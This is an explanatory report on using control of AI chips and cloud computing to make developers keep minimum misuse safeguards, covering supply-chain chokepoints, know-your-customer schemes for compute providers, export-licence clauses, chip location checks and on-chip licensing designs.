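# Using control of AI chips and cloud computing to enforce minimum safeguards against misuse

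## How chips and cloud computing could carry a safeguard requirement

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Developers train and run these models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips, whose computing power is known as "compute". Four American firms design most of the chips, one Taiwanese firm manufactures them, and five companies own about 70% of the world's AI compute. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls what passes through.

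Some researchers have proposed using the chokepoints to enforce rules on AI developers. To limit misuse, customers would need a minimum set of safeguards that stop their models from helping people cause serious harm before they could buy chips or rent computing time, and would have to keep those safeguards for as long as the supplier served them. People disagree about who should apply this condition (cloud companies, chip makers and export-licensing officials, or regulators of the finished service) and about whether infrastructure firms should act as enforcers at all.

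### From chip design to data centre

The leading designers of AI chips are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of total AI compute, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives Nvidia a share of over 90 percent, but that figure covers only graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres, which excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

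None of the four manufactures its own chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processor wafers and does the "packaging", which joins each processor to its memory. Three firms make the memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four designers were taking roughly 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging by the end of 2025, and nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of that year. They used only about 11 percent of the most advanced processor wafers, because phones, personal computers and networking equipment use those too. So a restriction on packaging or memory would fall almost entirely on AI, while one on wafers would need a way to tell AI chips from other chips.

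One step further back in the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. Governments already use this chokepoint. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that American export controls on advanced chips also cover chipmaking equipment, especially ASML's machines.

Each firm in this part of the chain could withhold something developers depend on. ASML could withhold its machines, TSMC could deny places in its production queue, the memory makers could hold back a component that Epoch AI expects to stay scarce through 2027, and Nvidia could refuse to sell the finished chips. A refusal at any of these points would affect only future supply, because chips already in data centres would keep working. It would still put pressure on developers, because the stock of chips is so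 new. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the last twelve months, so a developer cut off from new chips would quickly fall behind.

Most finished chips go to a few very large data-centre companies, the "hyperscalers". Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around five million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips and computing they rent abroad.

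All of the five hyperscalers except Meta rent out some of their computing capacity. A firm that supplies computing on this scale is called a compute provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also applies the term to firms that supply only their own AI divisions, so that a company cannot escape a rule by calling its usage internal. A compute provider can apply pressure more immediately than a chip maker, because it can refuse a new customer or cut off service to an existing one.

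### Training, weights and inference

Developers train an AI model by using chips to run data repeatedly through a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Each pass changes the numbers slightly to improve the network's output. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. Larger runs have very probably taken place since, because training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020 and developers disclose little.

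The total for a run is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak in the number format common in training. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, takes about 40,000 chip-years, or nearly five months on 100,000 chips. Far larger sites now exist. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost some $35 billion. A developer using the whole site could repeat the Grok 4 run in about three weeks.

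Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an earlier finding that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than large final training runs, and says that other AI labs show the same pattern. A supplier that looked only at the largest runs would therefore miss most of the work that produces a model.

Training produces a set of adjusted numbers called weights. For practical purposes, the weights are the model, and anyone who has them can run it on suitable hardware. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Copying weights means copying a file, which uses no scarce chips and needs no supplier's consent, so this is the one stage in a model's life when suppliers have almost nothing to withhold.

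Running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, is called inference, or serving. Serving many users takes a great deal of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which has around a billion users, split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. A provider could therefore make it very hard for a developer to serve the public at scale by withholding compute. Stopping a single user from running a model would be harder. Sastry and colleagues point out that an individual copy needs relatively little compute, which makes it extremely difficult to find out which computers are running one.

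### Why compute is called detectable, excludable and quantifiable

The standard case for governing AI through hardware rests on three properties, which Sastry and colleagues set out and Ansari repeats.

Compute is detectable because large-scale training and serving need thousands of specialised chips in one place, with the power lines, cooling and fast networking to support them. It is excludable because chips are physical objects. A seller can decline to ship them, a cloud provider can cut off a customer's access, and chip time used by one customer is unavailable to others. Compute is quantifiable because one can count chips and look up their speed. A provider that knows how many chips a customer had, and for how long, can also use the formula above in reverse to calculate the maximum size of any training run without reading the customer's code.

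Sastry and colleagues compared compute on these three properties with the other things that go into a model. They rated compute high on all three, and on a fourth, the concentration of its supply chain. They rated data low on detectability and medium on the other two. Algorithms also rated low on detectability, since it is hard for an outsider to tell which ones a developer is using. Talent rated medium on detectability and low on quantifiability, and civil liberties rightly limit government control over where researchers work. The trained model itself rated low on both detectability and quantifiability. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but it is hard to dispute that a warehouse of chips is easier to detect and quantify than a file.

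The three properties describe the hardware and give much less information about the work running on it. Ansari observes that a power meter alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. A count of operations also doesn't show whether a developer has trained its model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. A compute provider could find out much more about some safeguards than about others.

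### The weakest-developer problem

Suppose five developers offer models of comparable ability. Four of them block 99 of every 100 harmful requests, and the fifth blocks 50. Somebody who wants harmful help and learns how the five differ will go to the fifth and succeed half the time. If the other four improve from 99 percent to 99.9, nothing changes for that person, whose chance of getting help depends on the model most likely to give it, not on the average across models. A minimum standard that covers only four of the five developers may therefore achieve very little.

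This is the worst case. People seeking harmful help do not always know which model has the weakest safeguards, and some will give up after a refusal or two, but a patient person can try all five models.

A model should count as "comparable" if it is good enough for the harm in question, and a model well behind the frontier may be. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on hacking-related tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If the closed developers all kept strong safeguards against help with hacking and the open-weight developers kept none, the safeguards would delay access to a given level of help by around half a year. The gap may be longer or shorter for other kinds of harm.

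Developers also have commercial reasons to skip safeguards. Safeguards take staff time and compute, and they turn away some customers with legitimate needs, such as a security researcher whose questions resemble an attacker's. A developer that skips them saves money and may win those customers. This puts pressure on other developers to loosen their rules, even when they would prefer to keep them. A shared supplier could in principle relieve this pressure by holding all its customers to the same terms, but suppliers and countries would then face the same pressure to loosen theirs. Heim and colleagues wrote that their scheme for oversight through compute providers "hinges on its multilateral adoption", because AI work could otherwise move to jurisdictions with laxer rules.

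### Eight candidate safeguards

A minimum standard could draw on eight measures. In the rough order in which they enter a model's life, they are:

- Exclusion of hazardous training data: the developer removes dangerous material, such as instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, before training begins.
- Refusal training: the developer trains the model to decline requests for harmful help.
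- Testing for dangerous capabilities: the developer or an outside body measures how far the model could help with, for example, a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network.
- Security of weights: physical and digital protection keeps outsiders and disloyal staff from stealing the file.
- Limits on releasing weights: the developer does not publish the weights, or publishes them only if the model passes agreed tests.
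- Identity checks on users: the developer verifies who people are before they can use the model or its riskier functions.
- Filters on inputs and outputs: separate software scans requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones.
- Monitoring and suspension of accounts: the developer watches for patterns of misuse over time and cuts off the users responsible.

In the user identity checks listed here as a safeguard, the developer verifies the people who use its model. These are easy to confuse with the know-your-customer checks in many proposals for cloud computing, in which the compute provider verifies who the developer is and who ultimately owns it.

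The measures differ in when a supplier could ask for them. Data exclusion and refusal training happen while the model is being made. Filters, user identity checks and account monitoring do not exist until the model is in service, so a supplier that sets its terms before a training run can get only a promise of them. They are also part of the developer's serving system, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training is copied with the weights, but Sastry and colleagues note that cheap further training can make a model less safe. Weight security and limits on release therefore matter more than their place in a list of eight would suggest.

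### Which developers rent their computing and which own it

A cloud provider's terms bind only its customers, so how far those terms could reach depends on where frontier developers get their chips. The five largest American developers differ in this. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute each had in use in December 2025, with 90 percent confidence intervals. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s with the same peak speed as a mixed fleet of chips.

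| Developer | Source of its computing | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Uses the fleet of its parent company, Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Rents, mainly from Google and Amazon, and since May 2026 also from SpaceX | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Uses Meta's own fleet; Meta has also signed deals to rent | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
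| SpaceXAI | Uses SpaceX's own fleet, part of which SpaceX rents to others | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

The two developers that rent nearly all their compute accounted for about 48 percent of the five developers' total, based on the sum of the medians. Apart from whatever Meta rented, the rest did not come from an outside provider. Epoch AI estimates that all five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so much of it is outside the best-known laboratories. The table also leaves out the Chinese developers, whose chip supply is partly beyond American control.

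*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reported that Anthropic has to pay three cloud companies a minimum amount even if the chips are idle. Microsoft's minimum is $44.9 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Google's is $121.3 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment of its own in the first half of 2026, compared with about $321.4 billion in signed leases that had not yet started.

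Adding a condition to contracts of this length would mean renegotiating or waiting for a renewal, unless a law changed the terms. Some arrangements are shorter. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at its Colossus data centres until May 2029, and either side may end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's own filing that by November there were two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, with notice possible from January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other. SpaceX is the clearest current example of a provider that could withdraw a large amount of frontier compute within a few months. Like Google, it also competes with its customer, a point that critics of enforcement by infrastructure firms emphasise.

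The division between companies that rent computing and those that own it is shifting in more than one direction. *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described OpenAI as turning from building data centres to renting them. OpenAI then leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to an August report, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). In November it took a further 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity from the cloud firm TensorWave for six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI has also begun to receive its own chip through the chip company Broadcom, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which cites the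 company's filing.

"Renting" can describe several arrangements. A cloud company that rents out running chips has billing and usage records for them. A company that rents out only a building and its electricity supply knows little more than roughly how much power the tenant uses. A developer that puts its own chips in a rented building is formally a tenant, but it uses its hardware directly rather than through a cloud provider.

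For developers that own their computing, an outside safeguard requirement would have to come from a government or a company further up the supply chain. Meta buys most of its AI chips from Nvidia, so Nvidia could include the requirement in its terms of sale. Google mostly uses chips it designs itself, so the suppliers that could withhold something from it are TSMC, the three memory makers, and Broadcom, which ships the chips to Google.

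## The case for enforcing safeguards through cloud providers

A cloud provider can stop supply in the middle of a contract, which a chip maker cannot do once it has delivered the chips. Egan and Heim (2023) built a proposal on this difference in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Under it, the US government would require providers to identify their largest AI customers and could order them to cut a customer off.

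Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023) compared the two kinds of control in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department. An exporting government can decide which country a chip goes to first, but it has little control over who gets the chip next and none over what the new owner runs on it, and it cannot change the terms later. A cloud provider can keep checking who its user is, see how much compute the user consumes, and withdraw access at any time. Heim and Egan acknowledged that controls built into future chips might narrow the gap.

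Heim and colleagues added that cloud providers can give governments a second source of information about frontier training. Governments learn about it mostly from developers, who have growing reasons to obscure what they are doing. A provider also tends to serve several developers, so a regulator could reach many of them through a handful of firms.

In October 2023, when this line of work began, the pressing problem was that Chinese firms could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. By March 2024, Heim, Egan and their co-authors wanted the same controls to cover American developers, and the serving of models as well as their training. Misuse safeguards were an addition to these aims. Leading American AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and Egan and Heim suggested that if Congress or an agency made these compulsory, cloud providers could confirm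 compliance before granting access. Someone else would therefore have to write the safeguard standard, and providers would hold their customers to it.

### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues divided the work into four roles:

- As a securer, the provider protects the models on its machines, for example with guards and firewalls that stop a thief from copying the weights.
- As a record keeper, it stores information about customers and their usage, so that investigators can trace who trained a model that later causes harm.
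- As a verifier, it checks what customers tell it. If a customer says it trained several small models, the provider looks at whether the usage fits one large model instead.
- As an enforcer, it restricts or refuses service, for example by declining to run a model that lacks a required licence.

The authors judged how well a provider could fill each role with the tools of early 2024. They rated record keeping and cutting off accounts as highly feasible, since providers already do both. They considered ordinary security good enough against opportunistic thieves but inadequate against state-backed hackers. For verification, a provider could probably establish a customer's identity and tell roughly what kind of job the customer was running and how large it was (a later section looks at how accurately). It could not confirm which data went into a model, or whether the developer had run a particular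 safety test, without reading the customer's code or data.

Most of the safeguards in a minimum standard fall into that last group, so a provider enforcing them would be checking a certificate issued by someone else. The quality of the scheme would depend heavily on the issuer.

Heim and colleagues also wanted to keep verification separate from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer because of police intelligence that its own checks would not have found, or it might find a violation and leave the penalty to a regulator. Cutting a customer off completely is the harshest option, and they listed milder ones, such as stopping a single job, reducing the number of chips or imposing a fine.

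### The know-your-customer scheme step by step

Egan and Heim modeled their proposal for compute on the laws that require banks to verify who their customers are.

1. The government sets a threshold in total FLOP. Egan and Heim first suggested the amount that had trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In December 2023 they endorsed 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in an executive order that President Biden had just signed and President Trump later revoked. They wanted regular reviews, because better algorithms extract the same ability from less compute.
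2. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider establishes its identity. It collects proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors. It also identifies every "beneficial owner", meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it, and checks the answers against government registries. Most companies already have this information ready for their banks.
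3. The provider asks what the compute is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it. It keeps a record of what it supplied and what it refused.
4. It adds up the customer's chip-hours, which it counts anyway for billing, and raises a warning at 50 and again at 80 percent of the threshold. If the customer arrives at the threshold without having passed the identity check, the provider ends its access.
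5. It reports customers that match a high-risk profile to the government. Warning signs include a place on the Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods), money of unclear origin, and a request for far more compute than the leading models of the day require.
6. The provider refuses, pauses or stops service where the rules demand it or the government orders it. Providers that deliberately ignore the scheme face penalties large enough to hurt.

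The authors expected the burden to be light because so few customers would qualify. Heim and Egan calculated that reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days took at least 48,000 H100s and cost upwards of $350 million at 2023 cloud prices. At the time, a customer wanting more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which would look into the buyer anyway to make sure it would be paid. Grok 4's training run was five times larger than the threshold, so the same threshold would cover more firms today, though still only very well-funded ones.

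A customer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting its work among several providers. To detect this, Heim and Egan proposed that providers compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names two lists share. The providers would need assurance that antitrust law allows this. Heim and colleagues also argued that splitting the work would be hard. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold sits just above existing models, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten providers to hide it, and barely that many have enough chips.

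That works against a developer at the frontier, but less well against one slightly behind, whose model might need only two or three times the compute threshold. That developer could train the model in stages, moving the weights from one provider to the next. To address this, Heim and colleagues proposed that providers monitor how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total.

### Microsoft's licensed data centres

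The best-known industry proposal came from Microsoft, which would itself be one of the enforcers. Its policy paper *Governing AI* (May 2023) called for a new regulator to license highly capable models and the data centres behind them. Fortune (2023) reported that the data centre licence would cover facilities that run these models as well as those that train them. This went further than Egan and Heim's scheme, which largely left out running models.

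Microsoft summed up its proposal in three duties. The first, to "know the cloud", would require developers to put powerful models only in licensed data centres. The second was to "know the customer", by which Microsoft meant the people and firms using the finished model, whereas Egan and Heim meant the developer renting the chips. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), that in sensitive uses this duty might fall on the cloud operator running the model. The third, to "know the content", was about labelling AI-made images and audio and has little to do with the safeguards discussed here.

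A developer's licence would have its own conditions, which Microsoft listed as advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, testing by inside and outside experts before release, and monitoring afterwards. Smith told the senators that nobody could offer a model "until you pass through that gate" (Quartz, 2023). Because these conditions continue after release, they could cover safeguards such as account monitoring, which a developer could only promise under a condition on training.

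Microsoft's proposal would also let developers run their own data centres if those centres met the licensing standards. This could extend the safeguards to companies such as Google and Meta, which train on their own chips, but these companies would then be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues warned that a cloud provider and an AI developer have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports if they belong to the same company or have a close financial partnership. They recommended whistleblower schemes and direct inspections, backed by the threat of losing the data centre's licence or its supply of new chips. Enforcement at these companies would therefore depend mostly on government inspectors rather than cloud providers.

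### A developer without a certificate

Suppose a regulator issues certificates to developers that maintain the minimum misuse safeguards, and the law forbids cloud providers to supply more than 10²⁶ FLOP to anyone without one. A developer without a certificate asks a cloud provider for 20,000 H100s.

At signing, the provider checks who the developer is and calculates how much compute the contract would deliver. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, 20,000 of them produce about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in a month, a fifth of the limit. In a year they produce 2.5×10²⁶, which is over the limit. The provider may therefore sign a one-month contract but must refuse a one-year one. The regulator, not the provider, judges the developer's safeguards when it grants or denies a certificate. A developer that thinks the decision is wrong appeals to the regulator, and Heim and colleagues wanted a formal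 route for such appeals.

Now suppose the developer signs a one-month contract and keeps renewing it. The provider gives a first warning around day 72 and a second around day 116. On day 145 the developer reaches the limit, and if it still has no certificate, the provider must switch off its chips. Other problems call for judgement. If the developer said it was serving an old model but the network traffic looks like training, the provider can ask for an explanation, perhaps limit the number of chips meanwhile, and pass the case to the regulator, which decides whether to order a halt. Even after a shutdown, the developer would normally have saved its partly trained weights and could continue training wherever it found more chips.

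A developer that obtained a training certificate in time, based on a plan, would need a second approval to deploy the model. Before the public release, the regulator would test the model and check that the promised filters and account monitoring exist, and the provider would supply no chips for serving it until the regulator approved. This is the weakest step in the procedure. Heim and colleagues found that a provider can easily close an account but cannot tell which model it is running without seeing code or data. A developer with one approved model could secretly serve an unapproved one from the same account. If the provider found out and closed the account, users of the approved model would lose their service too, and a regulator might hesitate to order that for a product with many millions of users.

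Much of this would need new law. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that no American authority explicitly required a provider to stop a customer from training a model that might later be misused. A rule the Commerce Department proposed that January covered only foreign customers. A provider could act sooner by writing the requirement into its terms of service, but one that did so alone would risk losing customers to competitors.

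### What the comparison with banks supports

American banks must identify their customers and beneficial owners, scrutinize risky customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. The proposals for cloud providers copy nearly all of these requirements. Smith described the bank rules as critical to national security and the integrity of the financial system.

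A bank, however, can see the activity that the law regulates. It knows the amount, date and accounts for each payment, though it may not know whether an invoice is genuine. A cloud provider sees chip-hours, electricity use and the flow of network traffic, but the safeguards are inside software that it has promised not to read. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes reading that software technically impossible. Customers pay for this privacy, and critics of the scheme defend it.

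In other ways the provider's job is easier than a bank's. Banks deal with millions of customers and must report cash transactions above $10,000. Heim and Egan cited an estimate that American and Canadian financial institutions spent $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022. A provider would examine perhaps a few dozen customers, each of whom had negotiated a very large contract, so it could investigate every one in depth.

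The history of the bank rules is less encouraging than the analogy's popularity suggests. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and most banks did not comply. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion, as customers broke large deposits into amounts just under the limit. Congress later made this practice, known as "structuring", a crime. This is good evidence that intermediaries will keep records and file reports once penalties are serious. It is little help in estimating how much money laundering the rules prevented, and neither Egan and Heim nor Smith gave a figure.

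Gaps in coverage matter more for AI than for banking. Rules that miss one money launderer in ten still hinder the other nine, but if cloud providers miss one frontier developer in ten, everyone looking for harmful help can use that developer's model. A safeguards scheme therefore needs nearly full coverage. That is conceivable within one country because there are few customers to cover, but it is harder to achieve across countries.

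### If customers move abroad

Egan and Heim, who proposed the scheme, themselves warned that if the United States acted alone, its providers could become less attractive and customers could move to places with looser rules. In their December comment they added that American cloud companies might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners to escape the requirements. Heim and colleagues expected the riskiest projects to be among those that left.

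For the short term, they argued that customers have few good alternatives. American technology companies owned most of the world's large data centres in 2023. Data-protection laws tie some work to particular countries, and users get faster answers from a data centre nearby. Speed is a weaker argument for training than for serving a model, because a training run has no users waiting for it and can take place almost anywhere with enough chips and electricity. The ownership argument has held up better. The five hyperscalers hold most of the world's AI compute, and a developer that wants several hundred thousand chips in one place would find very few sellers outside that group, though one that needs 20,000 would find more.

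For the longer term, Heim and colleagues hoped for cooperation from other governments. They pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to set common standards against money laundering, and which publicly lists countries that fail to meet them. A similar body could align countries' rules for compute. But they cautioned that while nearly every government wants to stop terrorist financing, some may see lax AI rules as a way to attract investment, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes.

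Heim and Egan therefore wanted the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on how much compute American providers were selling in each region. Evidence that customers were leaving could justify tougher export controls. Heim and colleagues described a "club" of countries, in which the United States and its allies would sell the most advanced chips only to countries that adopted the oversight rules. They acknowledged that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only as long as the club's members kept their lead in making chips. The cloud proposal thus relies on control of the hardware as a last resort.

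## The case for building the requirement into chips and export licences

Google, Meta and SpaceX train their models mostly on chips they own, so no cloud provider can cut them off. But they need new chips every year to keep up. Some people would therefore attach the safeguard requirement to hardware, because a condition on chips reaches a developer whether it rents its computing or owns it.

The requirement could be legal or technical. A legal requirement is a clause in a sales contract or export licence that obliges the buyer to maintain certain safeguards. It can cover any safeguard that can be put into words, but somebody has to check whether the buyer is complying. A technical requirement is a feature of the chip that records what the chip does or stops it from working. This depends less on the buyer's honesty, but the feature can respond only to what the chip's circuits can detect.

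### Clauses in contracts and licences

An export licence is the Commerce Department's permission to send a controlled product to a particular buyer abroad. The department can attach conditions, and in principle it could require the buyer to have safeguards against misuse (a later section covers the conditions governments have attached so far). If the buyer broke that condition, the department could refuse to license further sales to it.

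Export licences do not cover sales inside the United States, such as Meta's purchases of chips for its American data centres. Covering those sales would require Congress to pass a new law or chip makers to write the condition into their own contracts.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a continuing duty of this kind, though it concerns location rather than safeguards. The company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. The announcement came while Congress was considering tighter rules on Nvidia's exports, and it gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

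A safeguard clause would be hard to check. An exporting government has little control over a chip after its first sale, as Heim and Egan noted, and checking the clause would also require access to the developer's software. Nvidia inspects customers' sites after shipment to confirm that its products are where they should be, but counting chips doesn't show whether a filter is running.

### Checking where a chip is

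The leading method for locating a chip relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. This sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. A chip in Shanghai therefore cannot appear to be in Singapore unless somebody extracts its key and puts it in a machine there.

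Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari considers the most detailed, concluded that a software version of location verification would be feasible soon. It would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell whether the chip is in Malaysia or China but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

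Fleet Intelligence locates GPUs using communication delays and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says it covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is a small share of the millions in use.

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Its main provision, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The department could choose signals that report a chip's location, statements from companies, or inspections, which differ greatly in strength. Rehman, who has no legal background,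 notes that the text asks for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, so an owner could have time to hide evidence.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the bill's tracking mandates in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for a check as coarse as that tool provides.

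By early December 2026 the bill was not yet law. Newsroom America had listed it among three chip-security bills that senators might add to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects President Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

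The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips and does not require misuse safeguards. A location check could still support such a requirement indirectly. If a buyer accepts a safeguard clause and the chips then move to a company that never agreed to it, the check gives the seller or government a chance to notice. Brass and Aarne also described "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location nobody could verify.

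### Counting operations and renewing an allowance

The H100 already contains counters that track its operations, memory use and power. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to measure compute on the chip, but Ansari considers it the easiest to defeat. Engineers designed the counters for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware.

Even a counter that nobody has tampered with measures only how many operations a chip has performed. In the training run of 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier, which takes 60 days on 48,000 H100s, each chip performs about 2×10²¹ operations. A chip that spent those 60 days serving a chatbot could reach a similar count, so the count does not show whether the chip was training a new model or running an old one. Nor does it show which other chips were working on the same job. The count could trigger a safeguard duty, such as requiring a developer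 to show a certificate before its chips passed a threshold, but somebody else would have to decide whether the developer deserved the certificate.

A design by Petrie, which Ansari describes in detail, combines counting with an off-switch. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling circuitry the chip needs. Every block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. To refill the allowance, the chip generates a random number and a regulator signs a licence for it. The blocks check the signature against a key in their permanent memory. Because the number changes each time, the owner cannot reuse an old licence. If the allowance runs out, the blocks disrupt the circuitry, making the chip unusable.

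The blocks would take up little room. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add fewer than 400 million to a chip that has 80 billion. Their number would make them hard to disable one by one, but they would be spread across the chip with no sealed boundary to protect them.

The research organisation RAND described a gentler version, "offline licensing", in which a chip's performance falls to 1 percent of normal when its licence expires. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them.

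Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips of this kind, and a regulator renews their allowance every 30 days as long as the developer holds a safeguards certificate. If inspectors find that the developer has turned off its output filter, the regulator withdraws the certificate and withholds the next renewal, and the chips stop working within a month. The regulator would have nearly as much power over an owner as a cloud provider has over a customer, which was the advantage Heim and Egan saw in cloud services.

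The chips in this example enforce a decision that inspectors reached by other means, without examining the filter themselves. Enforcement stops all the developer's work on those chips, including work on any model whose safeguards are in order. A one-day allowance would let the regulator act quickly, but a two-day failure in its own licensing system could shut down every data centre that depended on it. A one-year allowance would avoid that problem but leave the developer free to ignore the regulator for months.

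### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design, FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee. It adds a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. Instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through this processor, so it can apply rules about the content of the work as well as the amount. If sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

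FlexHEG is the only one of these designs that could check some safeguards directly. To verify which data went into a model, it could record a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) for each training file. An inspector could then search the record for the hash of a banned document. But changing one character in a document changes its hash, so a developer could easily disguise a banned document. The record also would not reveal a dangerous document that nobody had listed as banned.

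Other safeguards suit the design better. The guarantee processor could record which capability test ran on which model, and the result. It could help protect weights from theft, because it encrypts data from the AI chip. In principle it could also block a model from being served without an approved filter (a later section examines how well anyone can verify this). But it would mostly be unable to observe user identity checks and account monitoring, since developers can run them on ordinary servers.

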